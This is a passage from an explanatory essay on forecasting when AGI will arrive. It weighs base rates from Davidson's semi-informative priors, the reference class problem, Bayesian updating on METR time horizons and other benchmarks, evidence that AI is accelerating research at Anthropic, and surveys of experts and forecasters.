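For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had implied the highest probability of AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with 1% from his most cautious inputs and 18% from his most aggressive ones. For 2100 he got 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model,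 reports that the probability of AGI passes 50% sometime after 2100.

Davidson published these numbers in March 2021, about 20 months before ChatGPT. His model deliberately leaves out everything AI has achieved, so the numbers wouldn't reflect recent progress even if he had published them today. But the model does account for years that pass without AGI. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. In 2026, 4.6% is the better starting point, though its assumptions about researchers and computing are still forecasts from 2021.

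### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Nearly everything in the model depends on the first-trial probability. A value of 1/1000 gives a calendar-year answer of 1.5% for 2036, and 1/100 gives 9%. Davidson chose this probability by looking at four reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to calculate a base rate. The last column below gives the probability each class would imply for 2021–2036 under the formula above.

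| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI in 2021–2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 8% |
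| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson considered the declared goals of research fields the most informative reference class. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list is a biased sample because most abandoned goals are forgotten, and he chose the cautious 1/300 partly to allow for this.

The limit from technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 is a check on the others. If researchers are working on ten inventions that would each transform the world, and the method gives every one a good chance of success, then it predicts several transformations per decade, which is more than people observe. Past transformations are relevant to the question, but Davidson assumed there had been only two, and he allowed that they may not really compare with AGI. The group AI Impacts has good data on mathematical conjectures, which had about a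 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person's figures could differ from his by a factor of three or more. He also said it would be very helpful to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and see whether it would have been well calibrated. He left that test for future research, so the method behind the 8% figure has no track record.

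### Economic growth

AGI that could do most work would presumably make the economy grow much faster, and the kind of AI Karnofsky has in mind might push growth to 100% a year or more. He describes the obvious objection that nothing like that has ever happened. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived, and growth in the richest countries has lately been slow.

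Data over a longer period point the other way, because economic growth was far slower for most of history and then accelerated. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy report that Karnofsky summarises, extended this long-run pattern and projected explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, sometime between 2043 and 2065. At that rate the economy would double in under three years, compared with more than twenty years at 3% growth.

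So the base rate depends on how much history we use. Growth over the last 200 years suggests that explosive growth is very unlikely this century, while growth over the last several thousand years suggests that it is due within decades. A companion report considered both and concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were each plausible. Karnofsky doesn't treat the date range as a forecast, and he says that steady recent growth makes him particularly sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

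Growth figures also measure the effects of AGI, which could lag years behind AGI itself. Past growth should therefore shift credence in AGI itself less, whether up or down.

### Failed prophecies

Ryan Briggs (2022) makes a much less flattering comparison in *The AI messiah*. He imagines a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20, and that people will get heaven if they prepare and death or worse if they don't. He argues that the case for spending heavily on AI safety has the same form. People have made many such claims and all have been wrong so far, so Briggs gives these arguments close to zero weight. Surveys of experts from the community making the claim wouldn't move him much, since deferring to the equivalent experts would have misled people in the past.

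Readers replied with cases in which a warning of upheaval would have been right. A physicist in 1942 could have predicted atomic weapons, and a doctor in January 2020 could have said that a new virus might kill millions. One reader brought up the Aztecs in 1519, who were about to meet strangers with better technology, even if their priests' earlier prophecies had failed. Briggs answered that his class was narrower than "all great changes" and included only claims that a godlike being is coming and that paradise or ruin will follow, depending on how people prepare. Another reply was that many of these claims descend from Christianity, so few of them may be independent. If so, a hundred failed prophecies might count as only a handful of separate failures.

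Using this record to get a probability near zero has a more general problem. False prophecies show that people announce the end of the world whether or not it is coming, so an announcement is hardly any evidence. In the terms used earlier, its likelihood ratio is close to one, so it barely changes the prior. If a thousand cranks had wrongly predicted an earthquake in San Francisco, the sensible response would be to ignore them and look up how often San Francisco has earthquakes. Similarly, someone who starts at 5% for AGI by 2036 and decides that AI forecasters are just another group of prophets should ignore them and stay at 5%.

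The comparison should reduce our trust in arguments more than it changes our priors. Intelligent people have often argued persuasively and in detail that a transformation was coming, and others have believed them. A reader who finds the case for AGI persuasive should ask how often they would find a bad argument just as persuasive, and discount the case accordingly.

One version of this objection was that Davidson's model would also give the Messiah a decent chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson answered that the inputs would be very different. No serious research field is working on the Messiah, people have been waiting for thousands of years, and anyone applying the model would put much more initial weight on the event being impossible. AGI at least has an existence proof of sorts in the human brain. This seems right, but the difference comes from facts about AI and brains rather than from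 counting past cases. People who use such facts to decide which class AGI belongs to are making some of the judgments that the base rate was supposed to spare them.

### Who has to prove what

Many people feel that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts something extraordinary. Karnofsky agrees that this is a reasonable first reaction, and then asks how heavy the burden is. The rule for updating odds turns that into a calculation: divide the odds someone ends up with by the odds they started from, and the result is how strong their evidence has to be. The table does this for Karnofsky's credences in transformative AI, using Davidson's base rates as the prior. (Davidson's numbers are for AGI, which Karnofsky takes to include the kind of AI he means.)

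| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's credence | Likelihood ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | About 50% | About 7 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | About two thirds | About 8 |

A ratio of 8 is a real demand, but it is well short of the 20 from the single repeated test in the earlier example. This is what Karnofsky means when he says that the burden isn't enormous. (As he disclosed, his own organisation produced Davidson's report and the growth reports.)

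A bigger claim needs much stronger evidence. Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. If there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 human centuries, a randomly chosen one has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Raising that chance to 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio between about 180 and about 18,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is visibly not a random one. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and people built the first programmable electronic computers less than a hundred years ago. He still accepts that, after roughly adjusting for such facts, his figure is around a hundred times higher than the prior.

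A sceptic can accept all of this arithmetic and still object that it shows only that transformative AI isn't absurd, not that it is likely, and that a break with everything that has happened so far needs a positive case. David Hume made a related point in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) with the story of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, because he needed very strong testimony to believe in something so unlike anything he had seen. The prince was still wrong, and Hume explained that living in a hot country had left him with no experience of freezing weather, so nothing he had seen contradicted the reports. Similarly, if there has been too little computing power for AGI so far, its absence is little evidence about what will happen when there is enough.

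The sceptic is right that base rates alone don't justify a probability of two thirds by 2100. Anyone who gives that probability needs evidence worth a factor of 8 from elsewhere, such as measured progress. But very low probabilities need positive arguments too. In Davidson's calendar-year model, a 0.1% probability of AGI by 2036 requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 16,000, which means having thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 16,000 years. The alternative is to be nearly 98% sure that nobody can ever build it. Either belief might be correct, but the fact that nobody has built AGI yet doesn't support it.

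### The reference class problem

An insurer wants to estimate the chance that a particular man will live to 80. He is a smoker, a marathon runner, a Norwegian and a roofer, and each of these groups has a different survival rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most interpretations of probability face a version of it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. The problem is usually thought to affect only those who define probability as a frequency, since a frequency has to be measured within some class. Some interpretations do avoid it, but only because they don't make clear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

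If Hájek is right, someone who calls 8% a "credence" still has to explain why they chose one reference class over another. Devanesan (2023) makes the same point about doctors in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*. A doctor who switches to degrees of belief still has to decide which objective facts about a patient should constrain that belief.

An insurer with records of a million customers can test whether smoking or nationality better predicts deaths. Nobody can run such a test for AGI, which will arrive at most once. Some people conclude that base rates are useless for such questions, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do for AI catastrophe.

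Davidson responded by using several classes and weighting them by how relevant they seem. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the higher estimate dominates the average unless its weight is very small. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the right class is failed prophecies, which gives 0.1% for AGI by 2036, and a 50% chance that it is the goals of research fields, which gives 4%. The average is about 2%. Even at 90% on prophecies, it is still about 0.5%. To end up near zero, a person has to be almost certain that the prophecy class is the right one. Briggs may be that certain, but it is hard to see how the resemblance in form could justify it by itself.

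People often describe all of this as taking the "outside view", a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized for judging a case by how similar cases turned out instead of by its details. Davidson describes his own approach that way. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the phrase had come to cover far too much. People were using it for counting similar cases, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds weird. There is good evidence that counting similar cases improves forecasts, and Kokotajlo worried that the shared name made the other methods seem just as well supported. He suggested dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead.

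Someone who says "on the outside view, AGI is decades away" could mean any of several things. Based on Davidson's count of failed years, the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until after 2100. Extending the long-run trend in growth puts a transformation between 2043 and 2065. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put AGI at 2050, if it comes this century. Distrust of weird claims gives no date, just a feeling that AGI won't come soon. A listener can't check the claim without knowing which of these the speaker means.

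### What a base rate can settle

Base rates are useful for spotting unsupported estimates. Without further evidence, there is no justification for an estimate of 60% by 2036, and little for one of 0.1%. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% is wide, but it excludes many confident claims about AI.

The base-rate method is much worse at fine distinctions. The judgements behind the 1/300 figure are too rough to change when the definition of AGI becomes slightly easier or harder to meet, even though that could move the actual arrival date by years. The reference classes fit superintelligence even less well, because research fields have rarely set out to build something that beats people at virtually everything. Since a superintelligence could also do what AGI does, it makes sense to treat the AGI figure as a rough maximum for superintelligence.

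A base rate also doesn't account for how near today's systems are to AGI. Davidson thought in 2021 that considering this would lower the estimate for the next few years, since the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI, and that expert surveys would raise the estimate for later decades. Evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't would raise his 4.6% to about 13%. Evidence ten times as likely would raise the 4.6% to about 33%, and evidence half as likely would lower it to 2.4%.

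Adjusting a base rate for new evidence risks counting the same evidence twice. Davidson's estimate is already higher than the plain calendar-year figure because it accounts for rapid growth in researchers and computing power. Someone who starts from his estimate and raises it because AI companies are building enormous data centres is counting part of that evidence again. His estimate does not include AI systems' measured performance on tests at all.

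## How far measured progress should move a credence

A rise in AI systems' test scores favours one view of AI's future over another only if the rise was more likely on that view. Someone who expects AI to stall below the human level also expects scores to rise until it stalls. So the quick rise so far doesn't by itself prove that superintelligence is coming, though many people treat it as proof.

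### One result and two readers

Suppose that progress will either level off below the human range or continue through it, and that a year from now the best AI system can finish 100-hour software projects half the time. Suppose also that this result had an 80% chance if progress is going to continue and a 40% chance if it is going to level off, since the levelling off could easily come later. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 40 = 2. A doubtful reader who started at 10% for "continues" should move to 18%, and a more sympathetic reader who started at 60% should move to 75%. They agree about how strong the evidence is but still disagree about how likely progress is to continue.

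The result is weak evidence because it was fairly likely under both possibilities. If levelling off had meant that progress would stop this year, leaving only a 5% chance of the 100-hour result, the ratio would have been 16 and the doubtful reader would have gone from 10% to 64%. How far the result should move a sceptic therefore depends heavily on where they expect progress to stop.

Most sceptics don't say where they expect progress to stop. Suppose progress might stop at any of ten levels below the human range, and that each is equally likely if it stops at all. Passing one level rules out only a stop at that level.

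| Levels passed so far | Reader who started at 10% for "continues" | Reader who started at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 53% |
| 5 | 18% | 67% |
| 9 | 53% | 91% |

Passing the early levels should barely change the credence, and most of the change should come from the last few. With real AI, nobody knows how many levels there are or how many are left.

### Expecting to change your mind

Many people become more confident that powerful AI is coming every time a better model comes out, even though they expected it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed this in himself and argued that it is often a mistake. People who can already tell what they will learn should take it into account now.

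More exactly, a coherent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The doubtful reader above gave the 100-hour result a 44% chance. Their credence rises to 18% if the result occurs and falls to about 3.6% if it doesn't, and the weighted average is the 10% they started with.

A coherent person can predict the direction of the change, despite a common misunderstanding that they can't. In the ten-level example, the reader at 50% has a 95% chance of rising to 53% at the first level and a 5% chance of falling to zero. They can expect to become more confident, even though the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50%.

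Averaging also limits how likely a large rise can be. Let c be someone's credence now, and let q be the chance that it will later be at least k times as high. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average of their later credences would be at least q × kc. That average has to equal c, so:

q × kc ≤ c, and therefore q ≤ 1/k

A credence has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold.

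Someone who gives superintelligence by 2045 a 1% chance can give at most a 10% chance that their credence will ever reach 10%, and at most a 2% chance that it will ever reach 50%. If seeing AI systems run month-long research projects without help in 2030 would raise their credence to 20%, they can give those systems at most a 5% chance today. If they consider the systems 30% likely, their credence in superintelligence should already be at least 0.3 × 20% = 6%.

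The same limit applies to confident believers. Someone who is 99% sure of superintelligence by 2045 can assign at most a 10% chance to their confidence ever falling to 90%.

The rule assumes that the person will respond sensibly to what they learn. Someone who always overreacts to product demonstrations might correctly predict that they will say 10% after the next one, and still be right to say 1% now. But this exception applies only if the later estimate is the mistaken one, and people usually judge a technology more accurately after seeing more of it.

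In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. One surprise proves little, but someone who is repeatedly surprised by faster progress than they expected should suspect that their initial estimates are too low.

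### METR's task lengths

Cotra was forecasting METR's task lengths, or "time horizons", probably the most widely cited measure of AI progress. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is where that curve crosses 50%. (A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for five hours. It may finish in minutes.)

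GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. METR (2026) put GPT-5, from August 2025, at about three and a half hours, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it used.

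The growth rate has changed too. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, or a bit more than threefold a year. Its January 2026 revision gave a doubling every 89 days for models since 2024, and other estimates are closer to four months. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

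The individual values are much less certain than the trend. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take people eight hours or longer. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which equals more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. He couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

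Equal steps on the graph may also represent different gains in ability. The statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis argues more broadly in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI has a unit that, like the degree Celsius, represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. If he is right, we can tell that AI is improving but not whether "true" capability is growing exponentially.

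That weakens arguments from the shape of a curve, in both directions. But it is still true that AI systems now complete many of METR's tasks that take a skilled person a working day, when three years ago they could barely complete those that take a few minutes.

### Other series

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scored the best model at about 126 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, and estimates recent growth at 14 or 15 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which agrees well with METR's findings.

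METR's graph and the ECI both rely mostly on problems with answers that a computer can check, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If progress is fast on those problems but slow elsewhere, both will overstate overall progress. Someone who updates on METR's graph and then updates again by the same amount on the ECI has counted much of the evidence twice.

A different measure would have given a different impression. In late November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after their initial training, before the later training that teaches them to reason and follow instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a lot by GPT-6.2. Anyone who watched only this series would have thought that progress had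 stopped in 2023, while METR's horizons were growing more than fiftyfold. (Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.)

Some benchmarks go from nearly impossible to nearly finished in about a year. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September. Such scores depend partly on the test set-up, and OpenAI raised an earlier model's ARC-AGI-3 result by changing two settings.

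These increases are large, but people build benchmarks from problems that current AI fails, and developers then work on those problems. A jump from 5% to 98% surprises someone who thought the problems would take a decade, but not someone who always expected AI to pass such tests and then stall on work that is harder to test. Once systems can solve every problem in a benchmark, their scores don't show which of them barely succeeded and which could have done far more.

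A result that beats a written forecast is better evidence. One research group measures how long a task AI can do "in its head", without writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they predicted that this length would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but they can't rule out anything from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra nearly exhausted their test. Even 8 minutes would be well ahead of their forecast.

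### From tests to work

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It works best where a computer can check each attempt. A computer can also check the mathematical proofs from the same autumn that Mowshowitz describes in *AI #196*. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

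METR's November update tested some of this less checkable work. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The results are evidence for levelling off, because anyone who expected the coding trend to carry over to everything should have expected at least a few useful evaluations.

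Naam argues that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do, even in AI companies' own research. Using OpenAI and Google records of how often AI completes real tasks there, he estimates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes long at Google. Benchmark scores imply lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

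Part of this gap is unsurprising. The people METR timed were generally skilled programmers new to the code, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But neither point clearly explains a factor of more than 30.

The growth rate matters even more than the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve through these two points gives a 50% length of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% length of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. That is hardly any growth. (A curve through two points is crude, and 16 minutes is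 far outside the range of the data. But Naam, too, finds that the 80% length has grown much more slowly than forecast.)

On these figures, OpenAI's agents became much better at *sometimes* finishing a long task but only slightly better at *reliably* finishing a short one. Forecast dates depend heavily on which of these is measured. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that length in a little over two years. Starting from 16 minutes takes almost thirteen doublings, which adds only two more years at the same rate. But at about 19 months per doubling, the rate implied by the 80% lengths above, those doublings would take about twenty years.

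AI agents' skills are uneven even within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. A human researcher who plans the experiments and checks the work makes the system useful well before it could replace anyone.

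### Whether the inputs can keep growing

A trend can also stop because whatever was driving it runs out. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January figures, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing reinforcement learning from a small base. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can do ten times as much of it with 9% more computing in total, but one that already uses half would need five and a half times the total.

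The November update gives no sign that growth on checkable tasks has stopped, but that prediction covers another year. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 and lists it among the reasons AGI might come later than he thinks. He adds that improving may be harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because there are fewer examples of brilliant work to learn from. This matters especially for superintelligence, since a system could learn to match good professionals from their work and then run out of better work to copy.

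### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI might overcome such limits by doing research itself, as Good expected. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, where METR staff had access to unreleased models' scores and other internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

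This result is substantial and surprising. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who shared that expectation should now consider a fast rise in capability more likely.

How much more depends on whether the figure is right, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal speed look like acceleration. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching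 up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research by an amount that is hard to pin down. Anthropic's wording has also varied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly put the effect of AI at less than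 a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and even if every answer were accurate, the company wouldn't be 12 times as fast. If, for example, AI makes 60% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 45% of the original time, a speed-up of 2.2. Most of that time goes to the work AI didn't speed up, which is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

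A one-time doubling of speed is also very different from an explosion. Suppose superintelligence is eight years away at the old rate of progress. At a steady double speed, it arrives in four years. If progress is instead 2 times as fast as the old rate in the first year, 4 times in the second and 8 times in the third, it arrives in two and a quarter years. Both cases start at double speed, so a single measurement of about 2 is consistent with either.

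### How large the update should be, and what would change it

Davidson's base rate, adjusted for the years without AGI up to 2025, gave a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Updating it on the progress seen by late 2026 requires a likelihood ratio. Day-long software tasks, exhausted benchmarks and some acceleration of research are roughly what one would expect about a decade before AGI. They would be less likely if AGI were not that close, but far from impossible, because AI could still stall on judgement and reliability. A likelihood ratio of about 5 seems reasonable, which raises the chance to 19%. Someone who thinks test results are weak evidence of how well AI can do jobs might use 2, which gives 9%, and someone who trusts METR's trend might use 20, which gives 49%.

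It is hard to justify a much higher credence from these series alone. Reaching 95% would take a ratio of about 400, and even someone who trusts METR's trend would use only 20. Growth in researchers and computing power may also be counted twice, which is a reason to choose a lower ratio. The credence in superintelligence by 2036 should be lower still. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives only a 50% chance that, within ten years of AGI, there would be AI able to advance technology by a century in one year.

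Some of the next few results will be more informative than others. The chances below are illustrative guesses about what might happen by the end of 2027.

| Result | Chance if progress continues through the human range | Chance if it levels off below | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI sets a new record on the ECI | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.2 |
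| METR's staff find a quarter of AI-designed evaluations useful | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 |
| AI reliably completes two-hour research tasks at OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |

Another record-breaking result should change almost nobody's mind, though a year without one would be striking. Results on judgement and reliability would be much stronger evidence, because people who expect AI to level off expect it to level off there. A published figure for research acceleration in 2027 would also help, provided that outsiders could check it. A rise from 2 to 4 would favour an explosion, and a figure stuck at 2 would count against one. OpenAI's records may provide the clearest evidence. If the 80% task length there starts doubling every four months, it will rise from 16 minutes in October 2026 to about two hours in October 2027. At its recent pace, it will still be under half an hour by then.

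## How much weight to give experts, forecasters and insiders

Most people can't check METR's statistics or Thorstad's economics, so they rely on people who seem to know more. AI researchers understand how the systems work. Superforecasters did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and economics. Staff at AI laboratories see new models before the public does. These groups expect powerful AI at quite different times, and each could be wrong for different reasons.

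### What each group expects

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and Portfolio reports that it analysed 1,580 answers. Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, and the answers predate GPT-5 and METR's first time-horizon graph.

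In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. But the superforecasters' median year, if it does arrive, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

Other forecasts give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from computing power were in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 in late July.

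| Who answered | When | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| Panel of experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | About 40% by 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | About 40% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users, about 1,900 | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 103 (Playtech) | October 2026 | 66% say AGI exists already or will within five years |

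(The panel's figures allow for the chance that AGI doesn't come before 2100.)

The 66% in the last row is weaker support for AGI soon than it looks, because 52.4% of the same researchers told Cybernews that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two figures add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of the researchers gave both answers. They could be right if the breakthrough comes in time, but no one should be very confident that an unknown discovery will come within five years.

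### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the best evidence of how much wording matters, because it put similar questions to two random halves of the same group, which should have held much the same beliefs. Grace and colleagues asked one half how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

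The two halves gave very different answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw figures. In the first half, the median respondent expected a 50% chance after 20 years. In the second, the median respondent gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and got 17 years from one wording of the question and 34 from the other. They also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that progress forward. The answers about occupations, which gave the puzzling date of 2116, were later than all of these estimates.

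| What the researchers estimated in 2023 | Years until human level |
| --- | --- |
| Every task, starting from a given probability | 17 |
| Their own area, projected from its progress so far | 19 |
| Every task, both wordings combined | 24 |
| Every task, starting from a given number of years | 34 |
| Every occupation, both wordings combined | 93 |

Most people probably don't have a date in mind until somebody asks for one. They work it out on the spot, starting from the numbers in the question. A forecast of "50% by 2042" could therefore be off by a decade or more because of the question's wording alone.

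The change between survey rounds is more trustworthy than any single date. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, so wording can't explain why the forecast moved from 2061 to 2042. A change in respondents might explain some of the shift, since the survey went from two publication venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

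The question also has a condition that headlines leave out. Respondents had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes a world war, for example. Someone who gives such a disruption a 10% chance, and thinks it would keep high-level machine intelligence from arriving by 2042, should lower the survey's 50% to 45%.

Analysts can get different headline dates from the same survey answers. Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median forecast for each year instead of the mean. His 50% date for the 2023 survey is 2073, compared with the better-known 2047. He says he isn't sure the median is better. He also found that the press and other writers reported the earlier date for tasks far more often than the later one for occupations.

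### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over what a person should do on learning that someone equally competent disagrees. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Each should become less confident and think the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own, at least until they check with a calculator.

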